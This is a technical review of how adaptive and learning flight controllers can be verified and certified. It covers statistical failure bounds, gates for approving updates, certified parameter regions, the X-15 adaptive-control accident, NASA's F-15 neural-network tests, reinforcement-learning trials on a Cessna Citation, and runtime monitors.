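In the stability result, $\dot V$ depends on the tracking error and not on the coefficient gap. Once the drone is on course, $V$ can stop falling while $\tilde W$ is still large. The coefficients are certain to reach their true values only under a further condition, called persistent excitation:

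$$\int_t^{t+T}\varphi\varphi^\top\,d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \quad\text{for every } t$$

Here $\varphi\varphi^\top$ is the 24×24 matrix of products of pattern values, $I$ is the identity matrix, $T$ is a fixed length of time and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The condition requires the flight to vary enough within every window of length $T$ that any change to the coefficients would have noticeably changed the predicted force.

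Hovering in a steady wind fails this test. The 24 pattern values stay constant, so the data determine only one weighted sum of the coefficients and leave the other 23 combinations undetermined. Extra sensors don't always help. Some are mechanically linked, such as the two accelerometers on the same wing in Jacklin's example, so they add little independent information.

Suppose two patterns each have the value 0.5 while the drone hovers, and their true coefficients are both 1, which gives a force of 1 newton. Learned coefficients of 2 and 0 give the same force, so the drone holds its position perfectly. When it turns a corner, the pattern values change to 1 and 0.2. The true force is now 1.2 newtons but the drone predicts 2.0, so it pushes 0.8 newtons too hard until learning corrects the coefficients.

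An auditor can't tell from the coefficients alone whether 2 and 0 are a fault. Good tracking doesn't show whether they are either, because the tracking was perfect before the corner. The auditor also needs the recorded pattern values, which make it easy to calculate which combinations of coefficients the flight tested. The gradient rule leaves the untested combinations at their starting values, so the lack of change is no evidence that they are right.

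### What failure-free hours can show

When a property cannot be proved, the developer can fly the machine and count failures. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $\lambda = 2.996/n$, so after $n$ hours without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

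If 1,000 drones each fly 10 hours a day with the same coefficients, and the operator replaces the coefficients every night, each version flies for 10,000 hours. A day without failures can then support an upper bound no lower than 3 failures per 10,000 hours, and at that rate the fleet would average three failures a day. If each drone learns separately, each version flies for only 10 hours and the bound is 0.3 failures per hour. If the coefficients change 50 times a second, the bound for a single version is a meaningless 540,000 failures per hour.

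Aviation requirements are often far stricter. Jacklin notes that certification authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion for a single system without a backup. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the industry scale, which limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by the rule of three, the fleet would have to fly a single version for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 820 years at 10,000 hours a day.

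Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, avoid much of the difficulty by requiring less reliability from the learned component. In their illustrative analysis, a vision system that finds the runway is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches because conventional systems bound and monitor its output. By the rule of three, 30,000 approaches without failure would be enough to demonstrate this rate. They also estimate failure probabilities in simulation, and need fewer runs because they concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause failure. However, they exclude online learning from their framework because after deployment "inference would run on an unverified model".

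### Carrying evidence to the next version

Daily updates make the rule of three hard to satisfy because the rule discards all evidence about the previous version. If an update changes very little, some of that evidence should carry over. Bayesian reasoning, which assigns probabilities to the unknown failure rate, gives a way to calculate how much.

Suppose that the fleet flew one version unchanged for 100 days, or a million hours, without a failure. An engineer who began with no preference among failure rates would now give a probability of $e^{-rT}$ to the rate being above $r$, where $T$ is the million hours. The operator then installs an update, and the engineer is sure with probability $q$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. For the new rate to exceed $r$, either the old rate already did or the update made things worse. So

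$$P(\lambda_{\text{new}} > r) \;\le\; e^{-rT} + (1-q)$$

With $q$ at 98%, a 95% claim leaves 3% doubt for the first term, which gives $r$ as 3.5 failures per million hours. That is about 85 times lower than the rate one day's flying can support. With $q$ at 95% or lower, the old record adds nothing to a 95% claim, however long it is. Doubts about successive updates can also add up. Three updates with 2% doubt each could bring the total to 6%, and the 95% claim would then need fresh evidence. To keep the claim through a year of daily updates without such evidence, the engineer would have to limit the doubt about each update to less than about 1 in 7,300.

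The formula requires a value for $q$, which has to come from comparing the two versions directly or from a proof that the update preserves some property. The old flight hours can't provide it because they contain no information about the update. The conditions of use must also stay similar, because a million hours in calm summer weather are little evidence of how the system will perform in a November gale.

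Another way to count the hours is to treat the learning procedure as the thing under test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between certifying a frozen set of parameters and certifying the training procedure that produces them. A certificate for the procedure covers its average performance over repeated runs but does not guarantee each result. If every drone starts each flight from the approved coefficients, every flight is a new run of the same procedure, so all the flights can count towards one claim even though they end with different coefficients. Then 100 failure-free days would support a failure rate of about 3 per million hours for the procedure as a whole. If the drones keep what they learned, the flights can no longer be combined in this way, because those in March and December start from different coefficients. This is a strong argument for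 resetting the coefficients before each take-off, though resetting gives up any benefit from learning over months.

### How repeated testing wears out a gate

An operator who does carry learning forward could test each update before using it and reject any that fail. Suppose the test wrongly passes 1% of harmful updates. If the drones propose 500 harmful updates and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. On average, five pass. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) calls the sum of these error rates the total risk budget, which here is $500 \times 0.01 = 5$.

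A gate can also let a system deteriorate without making any statistical errors. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. Such rules often accept an update that is slightly worse in one respect, within a fixed margin, if it is better in another. In one simulation, each new version lost half the margin on one measure and gained a quarter of it on the other, with the two measures swapping each time. Each update looked acceptable compared with the previous version, but both measures fell by a quarter of the margin every two updates. With the simulation's margin of 5 percentage points, 40 approved updates would lower each measure by 25 points. The paper calls this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and found that it occurred consistently when the gate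 compared each candidate only with the latest approved version.

The policies that prevented it compared each candidate with every version approved so far and limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. If the limit instead covers the system's whole history, the policy eventually reaches it and can approve almost nothing, which statisticians call alpha-death. When the simulated developer's proposals alternately improved and declined, a less strict policy, which compared each candidate only with the latest approved version, had the best average performance. Feng and colleagues developed their guarantees for a patient population that doesn't change. They write that if the ranking of versions keeps shifting as conditions change, old data are little help in predicting which version will be better next, and even defining a bad approval becomes difficult.

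A gate can instead limit its lifetime risk by making each test stricter than the last. Wu and colleagues cap the total error probability for the whole sequence at $\delta$, and one of their schedules gives test $k$ a share of $\delta/[k(k+1)]$. The shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many tests follow. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test can have at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a useless update, and the 500th at most 0.00002%.

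This takes less extra evidence than one might expect. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the first test needs about 8,100 paired trials for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 5 points on a 100-point score, and the 500th test needs about 21,600. If the number of trials is capped, though, the gate soon misses real improvements. In one of their calculations with at most 512 trials, the chance of accepting a small real gain fell from 29% at an ordinary 5% error level to under 5% at the level allowed for the tenth test.

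Wu and colleagues tested the method on a numerical program with known scores, in 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one update that was not an improvement. With the full gate, no run did, though zero errors in 2,000 runs still leaves an upper limit of about 0.19% on the true error rate. The gate needed about nine times as many evaluations as screening alone. Ordinary testing at a constant 5% level also made no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the gate, so the gate's schedule of shrinking levels showed no benefit in this experiment.

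In a second set of simulations, the schedule cut the share of runs with a mistaken approval from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were approvals of updates that made no difference, and the system ended with lower performance because the schedule also rejected useful updates. This error rate counts useless and harmful updates together, although the difference matters a great deal to a drone operator.

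The guarantee also requires that updates cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error allowance has been used. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses the related problem that an update can change the conditions under which the system is judged. It combines a shrinking error allowance with a correction for that change, but does not claim to prove that the combination is safe. By design, its gate may reject every update indefinitely.

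*BRIDGE* (2026), a gate with a retrospective clinical evaluation, measures a different risk, the share of accepted updates that are false improvements. It uses a protected reference set to calculate a 95% upper bound on this share after the gate has made its decisions. If 100 accepted updates included no false improvements, a bound of this type would be about 3%. The bound describes the gate's record so far, and an operator can't use it to stop the next bad update.

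### Guarantees that cover each update

Any gate based on measurements may be limited in what it can achieve. In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers gates that use measured features to sort updates into safe and unsafe. If safe and unsafe updates can look alike, a gate that accepts fewer unsafe ones must also accept fewer safe ones. Scrivens shows that if the gate's error rate follows a power-law schedule and shrinks fast enough to keep the total risk finite, the expected number of useful updates it accepts is also finite. This result does not apply to some schedules on which the error rate shrinks more slowly.

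For a million proposals and a risk budget of 1, Scrivens calculates that such a gate can accept at most about 87 useful updates. This limit depends heavily on how well the measurements separate safe updates from unsafe ones. The preprint's formula gives 87 when the scores of the two groups are one standard deviation apart, about 40,000 when they are three apart, and about 600,000 when they are five apart. A developer with better tests for each update may therefore never come near the limit. The three systems Scrivens cites had separations below 0.1, where the limit would be severe.

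A gate avoids the limit if it accepts only updates that have been proved safe. The simplest proof uses a safety margin. Suppose the approved coefficients keep the drone at least 0.2 metres inside its route limit in every approved condition, and a change of one unit in the coefficients shifts its path by at most 2 metres. Then every set of coefficients within 0.1 units of the approved set is safe, and the gate only has to measure that distance. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, adjusting 147,456 parameters. The gate accepted 35% of safe updates and no unsafe ones, but its safety guarantee relied on an estimate of the model's sensitivity, not a proven bound.

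Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest such region they can certify. They give each parameter an interval and calculate the worst output that any combination of values within the intervals could produce. They widen the intervals as long as this worst case still meets the requirement. Any learning algorithm can then update the model, and the system moves any parameter that leaves its interval back to the nearest value inside it. This is parameter projection again, but staying within the region now guarantees that the model meets the requirement, as well as limiting drift.

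The certificate is partly statistical because it is calculated from a finite sample of test cases. With 10,000 independent cases, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' formula requires a worst-case accuracy of about 91.2% on the sample to certify 90% with 95% confidence. The cases must be drawn at random from the conditions of use, so a developer can't pick convenient ones. The intervals become too cautious in deep networks, which can leave the early layers practically frozen. In one image-recognition experiment, the researchers retrained only the final layer after the first task.

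That restriction would suit a drone like O'Connell and colleagues', which learns only its mixing coefficients in flight. If each of 24 coefficients may move by at most 0.05 from its approved value and no pattern exceeds 1, the predicted force can change by at most 24 × 0.05 × 1 = 1.2 newtons. Showing that the drone stays on its route despite an error of that size is harder, because the error changes the flight and the flight changes the next update.

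*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends certified regions to systems that choose actions. An engineer labels every unsafe action in every situation, and the method finds parameter intervals within which the system never selects one. A theorem guarantees that updates within these intervals stay safe on the original task. In one of the paper's two small grid-world tests, the system learns to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then learns a second lake with the holes in different places. After unrestricted learning on the second lake, 10% of runs on the first were still safe. The figure was 60% with a common method that discourages large parameter changes without forbidding them, and 100% with the certified intervals. All three methods learned the second lake perfectly.

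The theorem covers only the first lake. A drone that adapted to a new city under such a certificate would have a guarantee for the city where it trained, but an inspector would worry more about the new one. The method also needs a finite list of situations. If a developer described the drone by its position and speed in three dimensions, with 100 possible values for each of the six numbers, the list would have a trillion entries, even without including wind.

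## What tests of learning flight controllers have shown

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke apart in a dive, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. The plane had an adaptive controller, which adjusted its own settings in flight. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), who reviewed the accident for NASA, call it the only loss of a crew in a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

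The X-15 programme made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968 with three aircraft. Only the third carried the self-adjusting controller, the MH-96 from Minneapolis-Honeywell. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain how it worked. The aircraft responded very differently at different speeds and heights, so the controller's gain, the factor by which it multiplied an error before acting on it, had to change during the flight. With too low a gain the aircraft is sluggish, and with too high a gain it oscillates. The MH-96 had no table of gains to look up. For each of pitch, roll and yaw it calculated

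$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

where $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's own command, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only oscillations near half a cycle per second, where engineers expected instability to appear, and $k_{set}$ is a fixed threshold. When $y$ was positive the controller lowered the gain, and when it was negative the controller raised it.

The MH-96 was a very small learning system, with one changing parameter, the gain, for each axis. It was designed to hold the gain as high as stability allowed. Pilots rated the X-15 that carried it as good as the other two or better, especially during re-entry. However, the system adjusted the gain using only the size of oscillations near a particular frequency, so vigorous stick movements near that frequency could lower the gain just as real instability would.

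### What investigators could reconstruct

At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls, and Adams switched to backup systems. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre then went too far, and the aircraft began to drift off its heading. By its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, it had yawed 15 degrees to the right. The drift continued until the aircraft was descending at right angles to its flight path, and it entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left upside down in a dive. The MH-96 then began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which according to Dydek and colleagues prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, under accelerations of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

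Dydek and colleagues had no flight-recorded data from the crash and took this sequence from an account based on the radio conversation between Adams and ground control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the controller, but the original data were poor. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that arcing in the motor drive of an onboard experiment put noise into every channel of data the aircraft sent to the ground. One electrical fault can therefore both disturb an aircraft and corrupt the record of what its controller did.

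The investigation board recommended that the control room have a heading indicator fed by data from the aircraft, and that doctors screen future X-15 pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins*. Both measures would help people recognise that the aircraft was pointing the wrong way, but would not change how the controller set its gains.

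Dydek and colleagues later tested a possible explanation in simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spin, and its gains went into a limit cycle. Unlike in Adams's flight, the wing-rocking stayed normal and the aircraft never came out of the spin. Because the 80% figure was an assumption, the simulation shows only that a failure of this kind could have led to most of the recorded events.

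They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof, and it survived the same simulated failure. They conclude that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That claim is much stronger than the evidence, which is one simulated failure that they chose themselves. Orr and colleagues' broader explanation of the accident includes interactions between systems and oversights in the design of the pilot's interface, which a better update rule would not necessarily have fixed.

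### A network that learned without touching the controls

NASA later took a more gradual approach with a heavily modified F-15 fighter. Its Intelligent Flight Control System programme began with a neural network that engineers trained on the ground and flew in 1999. The network did not learn in flight. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes it as a compact replacement for tables of aerodynamic data. It gave the controller estimates of how strongly the aircraft would respond to a change in its angle or control surfaces.

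Engineers trained the network for the F-15's 1999 flights on data describing square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones, and its pitch handling suffered. They discovered the mistake only after the flights were over. Freezing the network's parameters had made it easier to test, but nobody had compared its training data with the actual aircraft.

When the programme restarted in 2001, the team left the error in place to see whether a learning system could find it. An estimation program calculated the aircraft's real responses during flight and compared them with the old network's values. A second network learned the differences, using only estimates that had passed a set of confidence tests. In the summer of 2003, NASA flew this combination with its output disconnected from the controls. Onboard equipment recorded the output the network would have sent to the controller and also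 transmitted it to the ground.

The program could originally estimate 26 quantities, but the team cut these to 13. A pilot's commands move several surfaces together, which makes it hard to tell which surface caused which response. For the remaining quantities, the aircraft flew an automated 15-second manoeuvre that moved each surface at a different frequency. This is a practical way to provide the persistent excitation needed to identify coefficients.

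Two such manoeuvres gave corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024 for the effect of the aircraft's angle on its pitching, a change of more than 50% from the old network's value. The corrections for the same angle's effect on vertical force were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections from the first manoeuvre into a simulator, the predicted pilot rating improved by more than two points on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10.

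Observing a disconnected network is a cheap and safe way to check what it learns against known facts, and in this case doing so revealed an error. But the network could not affect the aircraft's motion, so the test left out the feedback loop between learning and flight. The improvement in handling was also only predicted in simulation, since no pilot had yet flown with the corrections in use.

### The second-generation F-15 controller

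The next network acted on the controls and ran on its own processor, separate from the four redundant computers that flew the aircraft. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that using a single processor kept the hardware and software simpler but left no backup if it failed. The engineers therefore had to assume that the processor might send a wrong command at any moment.

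The network added a correction $U_{ad}$ to the ordinary controller's commands:

$$U_{ad} = W^\top B_a, \qquad \dot W = -G\,(Z B_a + L|Z|W)$$

$B_a$ is a list of values calculated from the sensor readings and the controller's commands, and $W$ holds the weights, the parameters that change in flight. The learning signal $Z$ combines the current tracking error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. $G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ limits the growth of the weights. For a single weight with $B_a = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, the two terms in the brackets cancel once the weight reaches a size of 2, so a constant error cannot make it grow further.

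*F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* (Bosworth) shows a simplified pitch network with only seven weights. Configuration files set the learning rates, the upper and lower limits for the weights, and the dead bands for small errors. Engineers could replace these files without rebuilding the flight program, so knowing the program's version was not enough to identify how the aircraft would learn. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) describes one safeguard for the files that set the safety limits. The flight computers recalculated a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, and would not engage the experimental mode if the checksum did not match.

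Pilots used a cockpit display to choose a network, a set of flight limits and a simulated failure. One failure locked the left stabilator, half of the movable horizontal tail, at up to 4 degrees from its normal position. The other changed how the canards, small wings ahead of the main wing, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The computers multiplied the canards' normal movement by a chosen factor, and a negative factor moved them the wrong way, which made the aircraft less stable.

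#### Limits on what the network could command

The main danger was a hardover, a sudden and sustained command that drives a control surface towards its limit. The pilot required that disconnecting the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight. The project also limited the load to 80% of what the structure was designed to bear.

The first safeguard returned control to the conventional controller when the aircraft exceeded set limits on its speed, attitude or acceleration, but it was too slow. In one simulated pitch hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, it never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed just within the limit.

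The engineers then built a floating limiter, which monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response. It placed a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move, and the window slowly followed it. If the command kept moving in one direction, it reached the window's edge, and the limiter then slowed it to the window's speed and signaled the network to stop learning. If a pitch command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second, the limiter disconnected the network. Fixed outer bounds also limited the network's authority. A pitch command beyond 300 degrees per second squared disconnected the network immediately.

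Larson and colleagues simulated hardovers after two kinds of failure:

| Simulated failure | Peak vertical acceleration without the floating limiter | Peak with it | Highest structural load without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Canard factor of −0.5 | 11 g | about 2.5 g | over 200% of design limit |
| Left stabilator locked at its normal position | 8.5 g | about 2.5 g | over 150% of design limit |

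With the limiter, loads at the plotted fuselage station stayed well below 80%. The team repeated this kind of test with a hardover at each half-second point in the planned manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. If a simulated hardover caused loads above 80%, the team did not fly that condition unless further analysis cleared it.

The limiter could be too strict as well as too loose. In the most severe failure cases, it sometimes disconnected the network within moments of engagement. The engineers responded by rerunning the simulations with a pilot's recorded control movements instead of a preset sequence, because a pilot could compensate for the aircraft's reduced stability. Clearance for those conditions therefore depended partly on the pilot's skill.

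The limiter is also poorly suited to unexpected damage, because the team set the window's drift rate according to the type and size of the failure. For a stabilator locked at its normal position, the pitch window could drift 50 times as fast during a three-second transition as before the failure, and 90 times as fast afterwards. This was possible in the tests because the flight computers created the failure. After real damage, the limiter would stay at its tightest setting unless another system detected the damage, and it might disconnect the network just as the network began to help.

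#### Who cleared it for flight

NASA's own project staff verified the network software. Larson and colleagues report that the staff wrote a test for each requirement, and that a test conductor and a witness both judged whether the software passed. The staff corrected some faults with new configuration files. They left others unfixed because they considered them minor and fixing them would have required a new flight program.

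According to Bosworth, the Institute for Scientific Research supplied the network software, Boeing supplied the main flight control software, and NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center was responsible for flight safety and mission success. The people checking the network had therefore not written it, which gave them some technical independence, but they worked for the project that wanted to fly it.

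The project relied heavily on limiting the size of the network's commands, which is how Burken and Larson say it verified the system. The redundant flight software was at level A, the strictest class, and the network's software was one level lower. Burken and Larson also say that an attempt to prove stability was inconclusive, although Larson and colleagues cite a proof that the tracking error and weights stay bounded. The accounts probably differ because the proof applied to the design equations and the team could not extend it to the aircraft as built.

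Engineers ran the same software test case in the design program, then as translated code on an ordinary computer, and finally on the flight hardware. The results from the flight hardware never exactly matched those from the design program, because the program calculated with 64-bit numbers and the aircraft's data link carried 16-bit ones. An inspector who replayed the learning from data recorded on that link would have the same problem. Each weight's value depends on its previous value, so small rounding differences could accumulate, and the inspector would need either unrounded data or a justified tolerance.

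### When adaptation made the F-15 harder to fly

Bosworth reports that the weights generally moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning. The simulated canard failure was milder than planned because the real aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted. The team started work on a software change to make the failure more severe.

In the locked stabilator test, one half of the tail could not move, so a command to pitch also made the aircraft roll. The network reduced this coupling but introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections make the swings larger.

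Bosworth describes this as an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the network's. Pilots compensated for the lopsided aircraft without realising it, moving the stick sideways as they pulled it back. The network then received pitch and roll commands that always changed together, which made its task harder. It was also changing how the aircraft responded while the pilot was still getting used to it. If a pilot has learned to add some left stick to every pull, that habit becomes an error once the network removes the need for it.

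NASA responded with an improved network. Larson and colleagues compared one flight of this version with a simulation, for a manoeuvre in which a stabilator locked after 7.5 seconds. The two matched closely, apart from a very small signal in yaw. The engineers had fed the pilot's recorded control movements into the simulation, so the comparison tests whether the simulator reproduces the aircraft's response to given commands, but not whether it could predict a pilot-induced oscillation, which depends on how a pilot would react to the changing aircraft.

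In a simulator session without any failure, four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each test. They remained much smaller than 1, and disconnecting the network caused a sideways jolt of no more than 0.08 g. The aircraft flew well, so the test passed, but a series of short tests would not show how large the weights would eventually become.

Burken and Larson count 14 occasions on which the floating limiter disconnected the network. Bosworth, in what appears to be an earlier summary, attributes all the safety disconnections to that point to very aggressive pilot inputs. Neither source gives the number of engagements or of necessary disconnections, so a false alarm rate cannot be calculated from the count. Larson and colleagues also omit total flight hours, which rules out even a rough estimate of the failure rate.

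Bosworth's plans for further work included an F/A-18 fighter that kept its production control system as a backup, and learning algorithms running on several redundant processors. Burken and Larson note that even a second processor would have changed the verification task. Two processors can check each other for hardware faults, but if both run the same update rule on the same bad data, they will compute the same bad weights.

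### Learning from scratch on a business jet

O'Connell and colleagues' drone at Caltech adjusted only its mixing coefficients in flight. The German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology have since tested a more ambitious experimental controller on a full-size Cessna Citation II, a jet certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes. The controller started each trial with no model of the aircraft and had to learn one while flying.

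Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, call this the first flight of an online reinforcement learning controller on an aircraft in this category. The controller estimates two matrices, $F_t$ and $G_t$, in a local model of the form

$$\Delta x_{t+1} = F_t\,\Delta x_t + G_t\,\Delta\delta_t$$

Here $\Delta x_t$ is the latest change in the aircraft's motion and $\Delta\delta_t$ is the latest change in its control surfaces, so $G_t$ describes how moving a control surface, such as the elevator, changes the aircraft's motion. The controller uses the model to estimate the future penalty for poor tracking and large control movements, and chooses commands that reduce it.

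It updates the model 1,000 times a second and gives older data less weight. At the nominal setting for pitch, each update multiplies the weight of past data by 0.99593, so the weight halves in 0.17 seconds and falls to 1.7% after one second. This lets the controller respond quickly when the aircraft changes, but the model in use at any moment depends almost entirely on about the last second of flight.

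The controller needs informative data before it can fly the aircraft. Each trial began with about 20 seconds of preset control movements, during which the controller did not steer. In the first successful trial, it then trained for 40 seconds and flew the last 40 seconds with its parameters fixed. In later trials, it kept learning throughout. A healthy aircraft at a safe height has time for the preset movements, but a badly damaged one may not.

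#### Thirty-six trials

The team flew 36 trials in November 2022, August 2023 and December 2023, and marked seven as failures. In two of the early failures, the controller learned a model with inverted parameters. If $G_t$ has the wrong sign, a command meant to raise the nose will lower it, and the controller will respond to the growing error with a larger command in the same wrong direction. The team recorded inverted commands in one of these two trials. Another trial failed with oscillations and a poor model, and in two more the aircraft had left level flight by the end of the initial manoeuvres.

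The grades involved some judgement. The team gave passing grades to two other trials that they also described as oscillatory. Results improved after the change to continuous learning, and the controller then passed 22 trials in a row. Even if these had been independent trials of a system that stayed the same, they would only support a 95% upper confidence bound of about 13% on the chance of failure per trial.

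In the next trial, the crew extended the flaps to 15 degrees, then to 40, and brought them back while the controller was learning. The trial failed, as did a second attempt at the same sequence. The controller had coped with flaps at 40 degrees when the crew set them beforehand, though with slight oscillation, and it had handled live changes to 15 degrees. Konatala and colleagues nevertheless mark their requirement for adapting to different configurations as validated, citing a successful trial at 15 degrees. Their results support a narrower claim that excludes live changes to the largest flap setting.

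Across trials with different flap and landing gear settings, the tracking error stayed fairly similar while the learned parameters differed considerably. An adaptive controller should behave this way, but an inspector who saw only the tracking record would have missed the large changes in its parameters.

#### The conditions they left out

The team had written 15 requirements and did not test four of them:

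- rejecting wind and turbulence
- a controlled response without excessive error, delay or overshoot
- tolerance of an engine failure
- handling qualities

The project's purpose was fault tolerance. Konatala and colleagues describe changes to the flaps and landing gear as an indirect way to assess it, but the aircraft's designers provided for those changes and the crew can reverse them.

Speeds ranged only from 91 to 106 metres per second. According to the paper, the controller cannot handle large deviations in flight conditions because its cost calculation leaves out speed and altitude. The design partly compensates by adjusting one setting according to the air pressure due to speed. The controller was tested with a search program that looked for the most harmful combination of errors in the aircraft model, then retuned for that case. Most of the errors were 10% or less, compared with the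 80% loss of effectiveness in the X-15 simulation.

The researchers who designed the controller also set its requirements and graded its flights. They had planned to connect the flight computer to a simulated aircraft before the first flight, but the aircraft model was not available in a suitable form. They did test the software in simulation and check the connections to the real aircraft on the ground. The aircraft's experimental fly-by-wire system had passed certification separately, but the certification covered the equipment that carried the commands, not the learning that produced them.

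The published plots show trials lasting roughly 100 seconds. If all 36 trials lasted two minutes, the campaign totalled 72 minutes of controlled flight, spread over several versions of the controller. Pilots were always on board and could adjust the airspeed, choose when to begin a trial, and end it after a bad response. A delivery drone that learned in the same way would have to detect bad responses itself.

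## On-board monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor on the hypothetical delivery drone has to finish its check within the drone's 20-millisecond control cycle. The controller reads the sensors, and the learned part computes a command. The monitor then compares the command, the coefficients or the drone's motion with limits that engineers fixed before approval. If everything is within limits, a switch passes the command to the motors. Otherwise, the switch passes on a command from the fallback controller, a simpler design with fixed parameters. The fallback computes a command in every cycle because there would be no time to start it after the monitor found a violation. The monitor and the fallback have to share the time the learned part leaves, perhaps half the cycle.

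Choosing what to monitor is the hard part. For NASA's F-15 programme, researchers tried monitoring how uncertain the network's output was, how familiar its data was and how its learning was progressing.

### Error bars on the network's output

NASA's Confidence Tool calculates a band around the learning network's output that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Gupta and Schumann describe the method in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. The tool treats the network's weights as uncertain, with a probability distribution, and uses Bayesian reasoning from the training data so far and the network's current parameters to calculate how much the output could vary as a result.

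The textbook calculation for a learned part like the drone's, which adds up weighted patterns, shows what makes such a band widen:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + \varphi^\top A^{-1}\varphi, \qquad A = \alpha I + \beta\sum_k \varphi_k\varphi_k^\top$$

The band extends 1.96$\sigma$ on either side of the predicted force. As before, $\varphi$ is the current list of pattern values, and the sum runs over all past measurements. The sensor noise has variance $1/\beta$, and the engineer's initial uncertainty about each coefficient has variance $1/\alpha$. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty only for the combination of coefficients it tested.

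The drone that hovered with two patterns at 0.5 learned coefficients of 2 and 0 when the true ones were 1 and 1. Suppose its sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 newtons and the initial uncertainty is 1 unit per coefficient. After a minute of hovering, the band is ±0.4 newtons. When the drone turns the corner and the pattern values become 1 and 0.2, the band widens to ±1.2 newtons in a single cycle, before the drone has learned anything from the new wind. The prediction is then wrong by 0.8 newtons. A monitor that limited the band to ±1 newton would catch this error, which perfect tracking had hidden during the hover.

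The formula also leaves out the prediction errors, so if a rotor blade chips while the pattern values stay the same, the band stays narrow around a wrong prediction. To respond to damage, a tool also has to re-estimate the noise from recent errors or give less weight to old data.

In simulation, NASA's tool responded to damage. Gupta and Schumann ran three cases on a model of the F-15, each with a pilot command at 1.5 seconds. On the healthy aircraft, the band widened during adaptation and then narrowed. In the other two, a control surface jammed at a different angle each time, and the band became much wider. One of these failures brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, and the network's output showed large oscillations. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. The band widened after the failure, then narrowed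 as the pilot made further commands and the network adapted.

In all these cases the band moved in the expected direction. The researchers do not report how often the true value fell inside it, so the results do not test the 95% figure.

A narrow band also doesn't mean the network is helping. Gupta and colleagues multiplied the canards' movement by factors ranging from −0.5 to 2. The network clearly reduced the jolt after a failure when the factor was negative, but made almost no difference at the positive end of the range. Even with a fully trained network, the damaged aircraft responded more slowly than the healthy one. Its natural frequency was 2.0 radians per second instead of 2.9, and its delay was 0.026 seconds instead of 0.005.

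Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, write that the tool also can't distinguish the best solution from a local one, a set of parameters that no small change would improve even though a better set exists elsewhere. They still see uses for it in flight, including as a signal to stop and restart learning.

### Unfamiliar data and unsettled learning

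Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues built two monitors for the programme's earlier network, which learned corrections to aerodynamic data (*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*). One is a novelty detector that compares the network's inputs and outputs with data from normal flight. It needs no examples of failures, which is useful because nobody could collect them all.

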